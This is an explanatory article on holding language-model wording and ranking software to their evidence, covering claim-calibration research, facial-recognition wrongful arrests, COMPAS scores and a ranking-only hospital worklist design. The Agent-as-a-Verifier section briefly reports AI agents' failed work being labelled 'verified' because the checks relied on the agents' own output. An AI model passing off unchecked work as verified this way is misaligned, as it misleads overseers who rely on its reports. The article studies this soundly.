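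These rules are harder to apply to general-purpose chatbots. FDA treats software that gives medical recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device, and the exclusion for professionals' decision support doesn't apply. But a chatbot that also writes code and plans holidays may have no stated medical purpose, even though it can tell someone that a mole looks cancerous. The dispute is then over whether the developer intended a medical use, and regulators may never consider the evidence for the chatbot's answers. By making no medical claim, a developer may avoid the review that a narrow claim would invite and still offer a system that answers almost any medical question. Covington notes that the January guidance announced no new policy for consumer health chatbots and didn't explain how FDA will regulate medical chatbots for clinicians.

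Software that drafts whole radiology reports will also be hard to fit into the four classes. On 27 November 2026, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced that FDA had given such a product a designation that can speed up development and review but doesn't permit its sale. One drafted report might state that the lungs are clear, describe a shadow as probably an old scar and recommend another scan in three months. Each statement needs its own evidence, and the model can reword all of them for the next patient.

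## How can a language model's wording be held to its evidence?

CureMetrix could limit its mammogram software to one word because the software had only one thing to print. A language model writes a new sentence for every patient, and a single verb can change the kind of claim that sentence makes. If scan A scored 87 and scan B scored 60, the hospital's ranking supports "scan A is more likely to show a bleed than scan B". The model could summarize that as "scan A shows a bleed", which the ranking doesn't support.

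Developers can't rely on language models to withhold doubtful answers on their own. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that five models answered 98.3% of fully specified factual questions and gave wrong answers to 38.5% of the questions.

### Four responses to weak evidence

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, illustrate the choices with Albert Einstein's date of birth. Suppose a model, when asked several times, gives different days and months but always the year 1879.

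| Response | What the reader sees | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | "I don't know." | Everything, including the year |
| Delete the claim | A biography with no date of birth | The year |
| Hedge | "Einstein was probably born on 10 March 1879." | Any sign of whether the doubt is about the day, the month or the year |
| Back off | "Einstein was born in 1879." | The day and month |

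A hedge doesn't change the factual claim, and here the claim is wrong because Einstein was born on 14 March. Adding a number doesn't settle the matter either. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) point out in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* that "an 80% chance" may describe how sure the model is rather than how often such answers are correct. If it is meant as a probability claim, it needs evidence of calibration. How readers interpret a word like "probably" is a separate problem for interface design.

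Back-off replaces a statement with a less specific one that the evidence supports. It changes what the system asserts, so someone can check the new statement on its own.

### An earlier approach: deleting claims

One earlier way to give free text a statistical guarantee was to delete doubtful claims. Mohri and Hashimoto introduced this approach, known as conformal factuality, in 2024. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, describe how it works:

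1. Collect answers to a set of calibration prompts, split them into single claims, and label each claim true or false.
2. Have a scorer rate every claim.
3. For each answer, find the lowest cutoff at which every claim scoring above it is true.
4. Sort these cutoffs. With 99 answers and a target of 90%, use the 90th lowest.
5. In each new answer, delete every claim that doesn't score above that cutoff.

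If the new prompt comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its cutoff is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all the cutoffs are put in order. So there is at least a 90% chance that everything left in the new answer is true.

An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claims. Chen and colleagues found that strict targets often produced empty or vacuous answers. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) criticizes filtering for the same reason and proposes calibrating how the model generates answers instead.

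### Choosing how specific each claim should be

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, add an option between keeping a claim and deleting it. Their method, compositional selective specificity, edits an answer that a language model has already drafted:

1. **Split the draft into claims.** Each one should make a single point that someone could check.
2. **Propose a coarser version of each claim.** If the draft gives the place and year of a treaty signing, the coarser version might keep the place and drop the year.
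3. **Score the support.** A scorer rates both versions from 0 to 1 against the available evidence. It combines a language model's judgement with simpler features, such as whether words and names match.
4. **Choose a version.** The system keeps the specific claim if it clears one threshold, and otherwise uses the coarser claim if that clears another. If neither does, the system deletes the claim.

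Huang and colleagues choose the two thresholds on prompts with known labels. For each pair of thresholds, they count how many claims the system would print (*n*) and how many of those the evidence doesn't support (*k*). The Clopper–Pearson method then gives an upper bound on the true error rate. It is the rate *p* at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing *k* or fewer unsupported claims:

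Σ (from *i* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *i*) *pⁱ*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.05

A pair fails if the upper bound on its error rate is above 10%. For example, 16 unsupported claims out of 200 is an error rate of 8%, but the upper bound is about 12%, so the pair fails. With 12 out of 200, the bound is just under 10% and the pair passes.

Among the pairs that pass, they choose the one with the highest utility. A supported claim scores 1 in its specific form and 0.6 in its coarser form. A deleted claim scores 0, and an unsupported claim scores −1.

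This is weaker than a full guarantee. If many pairs are tried on the same data, one may pass by luck, so Huang and colleagues call this a conservative calibration rule. The formula also treats claims as independent, but a model that confuses two people can get every claim in a biography wrong.

A test of the method used LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that ask for long factual answers. GPT-5.4 wrote the drafts, which contained 11,705 claims. For each prompt, the scorer and thresholds came from other prompts.

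| Policy | Claims printed | Share supported | Specificity kept | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the draft alone | 11,705 | 92.3% | 100% | 0.846 |
| Keep or withhold the whole answer | 7,365 | 98.3% | 62.9% | 0.607 |
| Delete weak claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 92.5% | 0.902 |
| Back off, with fixed thresholds | 10,948 | 99.3% | 86.3% | 0.852 |
| Back off, with calibrated thresholds | 11,085 | 98.7% | 93.8% | 0.913 |

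The calibrated method cut unsupported claims from about 900 to about 150 and kept 94% of the specificity. Withholding whole answers removed slightly more errors but also thousands of good claims.

Deletion did almost as well, however. Judging from the figures, the calibrated method left about 10,820 claims as GPT-5.4 wrote them, almost exactly as many as deletion did, and kept about 260 more in less specific form. Most of the improvement over the drafts therefore came from removing claims, and back-off kept a further 2%. Back-off might keep more where the drafts are worse, since 92% of the claims in these drafts already had support.

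### How much a vaguer sentence still says

A single coarser version of a claim may not be enough. "Born in Camden" could become "born in London", "born in England" or "born in Europe". *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) describes an approach called Selective Abstraction. The model writes a sequence of versions of each doubtful claim, usually four or five, and states its confidence in each. The system uses the most specific version whose confidence is above the threshold. A last step joins the chosen claims into readable text.

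One example is a 2023 advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard, which claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had photographed one nearly two decades earlier. The claim would have been true, and still worth making, without the word "first".

To compare methods, Goren and colleagues needed to measure how much information a vaguer claim retains. They count how far it narrows down the possibilities:

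*I* = 1 − log(number of entities that fit the claim) / log(number of entities of that type)

Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London. "Born in London" scores 1 − log(20,313)/log(12,352,844), or about 0.39. "Born in England" fits 135,340 people and scores 0.28, while "is a person" fits everyone listed and scores 0.

The measure gives higher scores to rarer details, even when they are less useful. For example, a patient's unusual birthplace would score higher than a common allergy that could kill them. Goren and colleagues say medical and legal uses need their own measures.

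The researchers compared Selective Abstraction with deletion on five language models, using biographies and prompts from LongFact. At each level of retained information, they measured the share of claims that a fact-checking program couldn't support from Wikipedia, then averaged this error rate over all the levels that both methods reached. Selective Abstraction's average error rate was lower than deletion's by a mean of 20.7% across models on biographies and 13.2% on LongFact. The largest reduction was 35.61%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies.

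A large relative improvement can still leave many errors. In a small test on ten biographies, the program couldn't support 81% of the claims that an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, had written. A strict threshold reduced the unsupported share to 64% of the remaining claims and kept about three-quarters of the information.

The best result on that measure also did not produce the answers that readers would want most. Goren and colleagues had another language model judge 100 pairs of answers for usefulness. It rated the edited answer more useful in 58 pairs and the original in 21, and rated the rest as ties. For GPT-5.2, however, it rated the original more useful in 12 of 20 pairs and the edited answer in 3. Often both versions were about equally accurate and the original had more detail. Strict thresholds can also leave a sentence with almost no content. For example, the method produced "Your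 friend may be experiencing an emotion" in advice to someone whose friend had stopped replying.

### What a guarantee for vaguer answers assumes

Jiang and colleagues built vaguer answers from the range of answers a model gives. They had a small model, Llama 3 8B, answer each question 100 times and grouped the answers by meaning. Starting with the most common answer, they added similar ones to form increasingly large sets. For example, if a model usually dates Brexit to 2020, 2019 joins the set before 2016, even if the model answers 2016 more often than 2019. GPT-4o then wrote a claim to describe each set, such as a range of years.

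The remaining choice is what share of the 100 answers the claim should cover. Jiang and colleagues use a procedure called Learn Then Test, which treats each possible share as a hypothesis that the error rate is too high, and keeps the shares for which the labelled questions reject that hypothesis. The resulting guarantee has the form

*P*(error rate ≤ *ε*) ≥ 1 − *α*

where *ε* is the highest acceptable error rate and *α* is the accepted chance that the procedure fails. The procedure doesn't require every vaguer claim to be safer than the one before it, so it can tolerate some bad rewriting.

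The guarantee assumes that new questions come from the same population as the labelled ones, and that the model and the rewriting procedure don't change. Jiang and colleagues met the first condition by splitting each dataset at random. An error is whatever the judge marks as one, and the judge here was a language model. The error rate is an average over questions, so a system could meet its target overall and still be wrong about most questions on one topic.

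Under those conditions, accuracy on new questions stayed within the guaranteed range on both SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Simply asking Llama to be less specific didn't work as well, because it tended to replace names with "someone" whatever confidence level the researchers requested.

Llama was also trained to do the rewriting directly. For a man born on 8 May 1994, it produced "born in the year 1994" at one confidence level and "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate" at a higher one. The second version is vaguer, but it also adds a claim that the original doesn't support.

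Ellinger and Groh trained four models to choose the right level of detail in their first answer. For questions about dates and places, the training target was the most specific answer on which at least 16 of a model's 20 attempts agreed. Training raised Ministral 3 3B's accuracy on dates from 38% to 70%. But the largest model, Gemma 4 31B, scored lower on a measure combining accuracy and detail than it would have if the researchers had cut all its dates to the year. On other kinds of question, Gemma often replaced "I don't know" with a wrong answer.

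A model can repeat a falsehood 20 times, so agreement between its attempts shows consistency but not accuracy. If its training data contained a common myth, the method could teach it to state the myth in full detail.

### Stated and internal evidence grades

Medicine has scales for the strength of evidence, so a system could attach a grade to every claim it makes. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested whether language models can supply that grade, using 22 open-weight models and 20,611 clinical claims, each assigned one of four grades from high to very low.

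When asked to grade claims in the test set, the 16 models that gave usable grades had a median accuracy of 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. A simple classifier that read the models' activations got 47% right. The activations therefore contained information about evidence strength that the models' grades didn't reflect.

However, that information was shallow. A classifier that used only the words and letter patterns in each claim had an AUROC of 0.789, while the median for classifiers that used activations was 0.718. Combining text and activations worked no better than text alone. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the activation classifiers on two grading systems and tested them on a third, the AUROC fell to 0.52, about chance. The classifiers had mostly learned how claims in each source are typically worded.

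So a developer can't fix the problem by reading the grade from the model's activations instead of asking the model for it. The classifiers could still help pick out weakly supported claims for review, but their AUROC of 0.69 measures only how well they rank claims. Where a guideline has already graded a recommendation, it is safer to copy that grade. The study gave the models only the claims, not the underlying trials, so the results don't show how well a model would grade evidence it is given.

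### Words reserved for kinds of evidence

A system can also tie its vocabulary to the kind of check behind a statement. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents that carry out computer tasks, such as repairing a database. Language models work out what the task requires, choose checks, run them and review the evidence. An ordinary program then applies fixed rules to pick one of five verdicts.

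| Verdict | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|
| Verified | Every required check passed, and all the evidence was decisive |
| Supported | Every required check passed, but some of the evidence was weaker |
| Partial | Every check that could run passed, but a necessary one couldn't run |
| Unverified | A check didn't finish, or all the evidence came from the record of the agent's actions |
| Refuted | Decisive evidence shows that the result breaks a mandatory requirement |

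Evidence is decisive if the check settles the requirement exactly as written. If the evidence is weaker, such as a sound test of a narrower statement or a careful reading of the code, the report has to list the assumptions that connect it to the requirement. This system is close to a claim limit for text, because the wording depends on the type of evidence and a high score can't change "supported" to "verified".

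Sun and colleagues used the verdicts to choose among five attempts at each task. On the 36 tasks with both successful and failed attempts, the system ranked a successful one first or tied for first on 30. A method that scored the attempts with the same language model did so on 24.

In two of the tasks, a failed attempt was still labelled "verified" because the checks relied on what the agent itself had produced. One task was to find the document that ranked fifth by similarity to a query, and the check compared the agent's answer with the agent's own incorrect ranking. When the researchers substituted a stronger model, the verdict on this attempt became "partial", but a repaired database that had the same flaw was still "verified". The rules for using "verified" were strict, but a language model still decided whether the evidence met them.

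### Where the guarantees weaken

Most of these methods turn scores into decisions to keep, reword or delete a claim. The scorer therefore needs the same evidence as any other ranking that is turned into a yes-or-no answer, including labelled cases from the setting where people will use it. Thresholds that look cautious can remove far more detail than necessary. In a smaller LongFact test, Huang and colleagues' fixed thresholds kept only 59% of the specificity, while calibrated ones kept 94% with almost no loss of accuracy.

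Goren and colleagues' fact-checking program also mislabels some claims. When they checked it against 500 human labels, about 8% of the claims it marked as correct were not. A system that met a 5% error target according to this program might have a true error rate well above 5%.

Calibration can also fail without any change to the questions or the model's training. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, studied systems that return a set of possible answers meant to include the right one 90% of the time. They changed only the temperature, which controls how spread out a model's probabilities are, and the model's numerical precision. Companies often lower the precision to save memory.

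On a set of multiple-choice questions, the answer sets included the right answer an average of 90.2% of the time when the settings used for calibration matched those in use, but 63.9% when they differed. Some other combinations of settings did little harm, so a developer can't assume a standard correction. The tests covered multiple-choice and classification tasks rather than free text, but the methods for free text rely on the same kind of assumption about calibration. Chen and colleagues found that conformal factuality also lost its guarantee when the prompts changed or the source material included distracting passages.

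### Why a ranking needs permitted sentences

Back-off makes a claim less specific, but it doesn't necessarily change the kind of claim. Suppose a language model writes a note about scans A and B using only their scores.

| Draft | Less specific version | What the ranking supports |
|---|---|---|
| "Scan A shows a large bleed on the left side." | "Scan A shows an abnormality." | "Scan A ranks above scan B for suspicion of a bleed." |
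| "Scan B is clear." | "Scan B shows nothing urgent." | Only scan B's place in the ranking |

Both less specific versions are still categorical claims. "Scan A shows an abnormality" is more likely to be true than the draft, but the vendor's ranking test doesn't support it.

A support scorer may not catch this. If it mistakes the suspicion score of 87 for evidence of a bleed, it could give "scan A shows a bleed" a support score of 0.95, which would clear any reasonable threshold. Raising the threshold doesn't correct that mistake.

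The hospital therefore needs a list of sentences that the system may use, such as:

- "Scan [A] ranks above scan [B] for suspicion of a bleed."
- "Scan [A] ranks [40th] among the [1,000] scans in [comparison group]."

Ordinary code can fill in the brackets from the scores. The hospital could add "Read scan [A] first" once it has shown that radiologists see bleeds sooner when they read scans in this order. Even when the wording is permitted, the system might decline to rank two scans if its confidence is low, for example because they score 61 and 60 or one of them is blurred.

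The check has to cover whole sentences, because a sentence like "Scan A ranks above scan B because it is bleeding" combines a permitted ranking with an unsupported diagnosis. It also has to cover the final text, because joining approved claims into a paragraph can change their meaning. In Goren and colleagues' tests, the final text fully preserved 95.6% of the chosen claims. It distorted only 46 of more than 24,000, but changing one verb can turn a ranking into a diagnosis.

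A hospital that wants freer prose could instead train a classifier to find and block categorical sentences. The classifier would have to recognise "consistent with haemorrhage" and "no acute findings" as well as "shows a bleed". It would also need its own threshold, and the hospital would have to test it on real notes to measure how many diagnoses it misses.

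## How can an interface keep a ranking from being read as a verdict?

Even if a hospital restricts its software to statements like "Scan A ranks above scan B", doctors may read that as "scan A shows a bleed". Police face recognition has had this problem for years. The software ranks photographs by how closely they resemble a suspect, and officers have arrested innocent people because of the results. Records from several of those cases show where people began treating a ranking as an identification, which helps designers decide what a screen should display.

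### How a face search produces a list

*What Defense Counsel Should Know About Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), which Clare Garvie wrote for the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), describes a typical search. An officer chooses a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image. The software turns the face into a set of numbers and compares them with those for every photo in a database, which might hold arrest or driving licence photos. It then ranks the closest photos, often with a similarity score for each. The list can be empty or contain hundreds of people, and someone has to decide which of them, if any, is the suspect.

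The score measures how alike two images are. The chance that they show the same person also depends on who else is in the database. In an invented example, a database holds photos of 10 million people, and the software gives one innocent person in a million a score above 90. Each search then returns about 10 innocent people above 90. Suppose the suspect is in the database in half of all searches and scores above 90 in nine-tenths of those. In 100 searches, about 45 suspects and 1,000 innocent people score above 90, so a candidate with that score is the right person about 4% of the time. With a database of 100,000 people and the same assumptions, the figure is about 82%.

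The top-ranked photo may not show the suspect. Suppose the suspect's photo scores 96 and the closest lookalike scores 93. If the suspect's photo weren't in the database, the lookalike would rank first with the same 93. A cutoff would leave the list empty in that case only if every lookalike scored below it.

NACDL repeats a comparison between a 75% "match" and an eyewitness who is 75% sure. A similarity score can be read as that kind of confidence only if someone has calibrated it for that database and image quality. A single cutoff can also produce very different error rates for different groups. In a letter to a Maryland police chief, the American Civil Liberties Union (2026) cites government tests from several years ago in which false matches were up to 100 times as common for Asian and Black people.

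### The standard warning

Police departments usually deal with this by attaching a warning to the result. A November 2025 draft standard from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, open for public comment until May 2026, would require one. Fitzgerald (2026), in *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong*, quotes the wording, which calls the result "an investigative lead only" and not a positive identification. Under the draft, police should also call the result only a "lead", and should not arrest anyone on the lead alone or rely on an eyewitness as the only corroboration.

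Most of this advice is familiar. NACDL found similar warnings at the Michigan State Police and the New York Police Department, and the Department of Justice recommends using candidates only as leads. SWGDE, a working group on digital evidence, says that even a trained examiner's comparison of two faces isn't a positive identification.

Wessler (2024) argues in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* that these warnings don't work. Police in Louisiana obtained a warrant for Randal Quran Reid using only a false result from Clearview AI, a company whose software searches photos collected from the internet. Their agency had signed a contract acknowledging that officers must verify such results. In Indiana, a detective obtained a warrant by stating that the software had been used to "positively identify" the suspect.

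These cases show that a warning can fail, but not how often, because leads that police check and discard rarely make the news. The warning is also the same on every result, so it can't help an officer tell a good lead from a bad one.

### From a lead to an arrest

Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a 12-year-old girl in November 2023. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search for them, which returned Robert Dillon, who lived about 300 miles away, as a "93 percent match", according to Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. The system reportedly used software from IDEMIA. In a position paper, IDEMIA (2025) describes the output as a list of potential candidates for a forensic examiner to evaluate, which is a much weaker claim than "93 percent match".

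Two witnesses then picked Dillon's photo from a group of similar ones. The police cite this as evidence that they didn't rely on face recognition alone. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), the lead investigator, a Jacksonville Beach officer, swore the affidavit for the arrest warrant. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, but prosecutors filed no charges. The sheriff whose office ran the search has since said that a face recognition hit isn't probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

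Dillon sued in June 2026, and other parts of the story are still allegations. *AI facial recognition technology under scrutiny in Florida lawsuit* reports that the search allegedly used phone photos of footage on a computer screen. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* accuses the police of leaving facts out of the warrant application, including that the suspect was a regular at the restaurant where the incident took place and that a search of licence plate records hadn't found Dillon's car nearby. In a separate Jacksonville case, a North Carolina man spent more than 50 days in jail over a crime he didn't commit. Prosecutors cited a face match before dropping the case, according to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026).

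Detectives in Fargo, North Dakota, misunderstood which picture Clearview's software had searched. They were investigating a woman who had used a fake ID to withdraw money from banks. Police in neighbouring West Fargo had a similar case and ran the photo on a fake ID through the software, which returned Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. West Fargo's police chief described the result as a "potential suspect with similar features", according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). West Fargo police didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone, but they passed the lead to Fargo.

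MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that the chief later admitted that the city's detectives had wrongly assumed West Fargo had searched the surveillance images too. Even a correct match would only have shown whose photo was on the card, and a criminal can put anyone's photo on a fake ID. Lipps became a suspect after a Fargo detective compared the surveillance video with her licence and social media photos. According to FindLaw, the chief noted that a prosecutor also asserted probable cause and a judge agreed.

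Police arrested Lipps in July 2025, and she spent more than five months in custody. Prosecutors dropped the charges after she and her lawyer produced bank records placing her in Tennessee, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). Her lawsuit alleges that she didn't look like the woman in the video and that the detective failed to investigate properly. The city denies her allegations and has asked a judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

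In Kimberlee Williams's case, a lead was stated more strongly each time someone wrote it down. In late 2019 and early 2020, someone impersonated customers at bank branches in Maryland. A bank investigator sent out an alert, and an unknown person ran a face search in response. The ACLU, which represents Williams, quotes the documents that followed.

| Stage | Wording |
|---|---|
| The search, as the bank investigator described it on 3 March 2020 | The alert "suggested, using facial recognition software, Kimberlee Williams as the suspect" |
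| The investigator's own photo comparison, in the same memo | It "resulted in the identification of Williams" |
| The investigator's memo to a second county's police on 13 March | "the impostor was recognized as Kimberlee Williams" |
| That county's police report in April | The same sentence, copied word for word |

The 13 March memo didn't mention face recognition. The detective who received it compared Williams's old arrest photos with the bank's footage and concluded that Williams was the impostor. A detective in another county emailed that it was unclear how the bank had identified Williams and that the police needed a separate verification. That email came 12 days after the date on the statement of charges, but 14 months before Williams's arrest. She lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. She spent six months in jail before prosecutors in three counties dropped all the charges.

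### Why a second look adds so little

In all three cases, someone compared faces again after the search, and the comparison seemed to confirm the result. The ACLU argues that it confirmed only that the software had found similar faces, as it is designed to do. Fitzgerald makes the same point by contrasting face matches with fingerprints. If a fingerprint wrongly leads police to an innocent person, that person probably won't look like the culprit, and a witness may notice. A false face match leads police to someone who does look like the culprit, so the witness is likely to make the same mistake as the software.

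Training doesn't reliably solve this. Fitzgerald cites a 2018 study of face matching by Heyer and colleagues in which 150 novices made errors 19% of the time. Among 99 professional reviewers, the error rate was 24% for those who did up to 10 comparisons a day and 10% for those who did more than 50. An interface that relies on "human review" therefore needs evidence about the reviewers. It also has to keep their judgement separate from the software's, for example by having a second reviewer examine the photos without knowing what the first one decided.

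### What Detroit changed

Detroit has gone further than a warning. Its police arrested Robert Williams after a false match and a photo lineup. The person who picked out his photo was a store employee who hadn't been present at the theft. Williams sued, and the 2024 settlement is attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). The court can enforce it for four years. The main rules are:

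- Police may not arrest someone, or ask for a warrant, on a face recognition lead plus a lineup. They need additional independent and reliable evidence.
- A photo lineup may not include a picture from a face search, and a supervisor must first confirm that reliable independent evidence points to the suspect.
- A second examiner and a supervisor must sign off on every lead, and two commanding officers must approve any arrest that follows.
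- A lead report must accompany any request for a warrant. It shows the original probe image, any edits, and anything that makes the result less reliable, such as poor lighting.
- The report also gives the date of the candidate's photo and the number of other photos of that person in the database.

The last item can expose a weak match. If the database holds eight photos of a man and only one of them resembles the suspect, the other seven are a reason for doubt. The form's warning is also unusually specific, stating that any result "will always be false" if the suspect's photo isn't in the database.

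A report like this would have shown Fargo's detectives that West Fargo had searched an ID card. But Detroit's own examiners fill in the form, while the results in Fargo and Maryland came from outside searches. The ACLU wants Maryland police to stop relying on outside searches. Fargo's chief has banned other police departments' systems and allows only state and federal ones, according to Biometric Update's *Fargo facial recognition saga sees police admit errors*.

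The Detroit Police Department ran nine facial recognition searches in 2025, down from 28 in 2024. The local news site BridgeDetroit reports that the 2025 figure was 91% below that for 2023, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead. The department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) recorded no policy violations for the year up to 28 December.

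The fall in searches probably began before the August 2024 policy changes that the department credits for it. Even if all 28 searches in 2024 took place before August, that is only four a month, about half the rate in 2023. The figures also don't show whether officers now interpret leads more carefully, and with one lead in a year, there is little to test the new rules on. The department told BridgeDetroit it has no data on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction. It has completed the audit of past cases that the settlement required but couldn't immediately provide a summary.

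### Risk scores in court

Criminal courts use rankings of people too. COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 that ranks them against a norm group, a sample of offenders chosen for comparison. A score of 8 means that the defendant scored higher than about 70% of that group. Scores of 1 to 4 are usually labeled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". Because the labels depend only on rank, about 30% of the norm group would still be labeled "high" risk if reoffending fell by half.

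Readers are likely to take "high" as a statement about what the defendant will do. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, followed more than 7,000 people for two years after their arrests in Broward County, Florida. Of the people it counted as predicted to commit a violent crime, only 20% were charged with one. The scores could still have ranked people usefully, as with the mammogram software.

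In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. It also required written warnings in any presentence report that contains a score. Judges must learn that:

- the maker had refused to disclose how it calculates the scores, on the ground that the method is a trade secret
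- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies had questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin
- the tool's makers didn't develop it for sentencing

These warnings are more informative than "investigative lead only" because they state what validation is missing and what the tool was built for. But they still leave the score labeled "high" and give the judge nothing to use instead. A local count, such as how many people out of 100 with that score reoffended, would be more useful. Without one, the report could drop the label and print "scored higher than 70% of the comparison group".

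### How people respond to labels, words and numbers

Controlled experiments suggest that labels influence people even when they can see the evidence themselves. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some also saw a label giving an earlier decision on whether the faces belonged to the same person. The labels shifted ratings by a full step on the response scale, whether volunteers thought the decision came from a computer or a human. Volunteers told matching pairs from non-matching ones as well as they did without labels, but the labels changed how much similarity they needed to call something a match. Someone reviewing a face search result labelled "match" may therefore examine the photos carefully and still accept weaker evidence.

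Expressing uncertainty in words can help, but the phrasing matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with those answers less often and were more accurate themselves, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant, and the police disclaimer is also impersonal.

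Extra text can also make people too confident. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations increased people's confidence in a model's answers even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between the answers' perceived and actual accuracy. An interface can't adjust its wording this way using an uncalibrated suspicion score.

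Percentages are easy to misread even when they are correct. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, gave 48 doctors the figures they needed to work out the chance that a patient with a positive test was ill. The doctors got 10% of the problems right when the figures were probabilities and 46% when the same information came as counts of people. A hospital with enough evidence to report a positive predictive value should therefore write "8 of every 100 people with this result have the condition" instead of a bare percentage.

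None of these experiments tested police officers using candidate lists or radiologists using a worklist. Their results are good reasons to avoid certain designs, but a hospital still has to test its interface with its own staff.

### A ranking-only screen for the hospital

The hospital's head-scan software, which the vendor tested only for ranking, could show a worklist with four things for each scan:

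- its place and the size of the list, such as "2nd of 20 scans waiting"
- the time when the software made the list
- the software version and scanner, with a notice if the vendor's test didn't include that scanner
- a fixed sentence: "Scans are in order of suspicion for bleeding. The first scan may be clear."

The screen would not show the score or any percentage derived from it. It would also leave out red borders, words such as "positive" or "detected", and marks on the image. American rules for triage software already forbid such marks. Engineers would still log the scores so that they could check the software later. Radiologists wouldn't see whether the top scan scored 99 or 45, but the vendor's ranking test doesn't clearly establish what that difference means.

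The screen shouldn't rank a scan that scored 87 above one that scored 86 if testing can't show that the order means anything. It could group scores into fixed bands and show every scan in a band as tied, for example as "joint 2nd", shuffling their order for each reader. Two scans on either side of a boundary will still look more different than they are. Treating any two scans within three points as tied would be inconsistent, because 87 would tie with 85 and 85 with 83, but 87 wouldn't tie with 83.

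Shuffling also lets the hospital test whether a scan's position influences how radiologists read it. Chance decides which of the tied scans appears first, so if radiologists report bleeds more often in the first scan than in the others, its position must be the cause.

The interface can let users answer "none of these." After opening every scan, a radiologist could record that none of them shows a bleed. In a face search, an examiner could record that none of the candidates matches. The screen should present this answer as an ordinary result, because an examiner who has to explain an empty result but not a match will feel pressure to choose someone.

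The software wouldn't export a row on its own, so anyone sending the result to another ward would have to send the whole list with the fixed sentence. The file would expire when a new scan joined the queue, because the ranks would then be out of date. A face search result would also include the original probe image, so that nobody could mistake a search of an ID card for a search of surveillance footage.

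Another AI agent, such as one that writes patient notes, may read the worklist. It would have to copy the approved sentence exactly or leave the ranking out, and it couldn't use a scan's rank as grounds for a diagnosis. Ordinary code would check the note against the hospital's list of permitted sentences. The note should also link back to the worklist, because the next agent may see only the note. In Kimberlee Williams's case, two memos were enough to turn "suggested" into "recognized", and by then the reader could no longer see that software was involved.

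Each measure can fail, and most of the failures would show up only when people use the system.

| Measure | How it could fail | What a user test would show |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the list, with no score | Doctors take first place to mean a bleed | They report more bleeds in a clear scan when it is at the top than when the same scan is lower down |
| No colours or verdict words | Staff invent their own, such as "the positives" for the top five | The words turn up in handover notes and conversations |
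| Shuffled ties | Readers ignore "joint 2nd" and trust the order they see | They report more bleeds in whichever tied scan appears first |
| "None of these" | Readers avoid it, or click it out of habit | They rarely choose it on lists with no bleeds, or often choose it on lists with one |
| Whole-list exports | Someone sends a screenshot or phones the ward | A doctor on that ward, asked what the software found, answers "a bleed" |
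| Fixed sentence for agents | The agent puts a diagnosis in another part of the note | Readers of the note report a diagnosis that isn't on the screen |

For the main test, radiologists could read past scans for which the hospital knows whether there was a bleed. Some would use the ranking-only screen and others a version with scores and red borders. Some lists would contain no bleeds. Suppose the ranking-only screen reduces the share of clear scans that radiologists report as bleeds from 10% to 5%. The hospital would need about 430 readings of clear scans with each screen to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, and more in practice because readings by the same radiologist tend to resemble each other.

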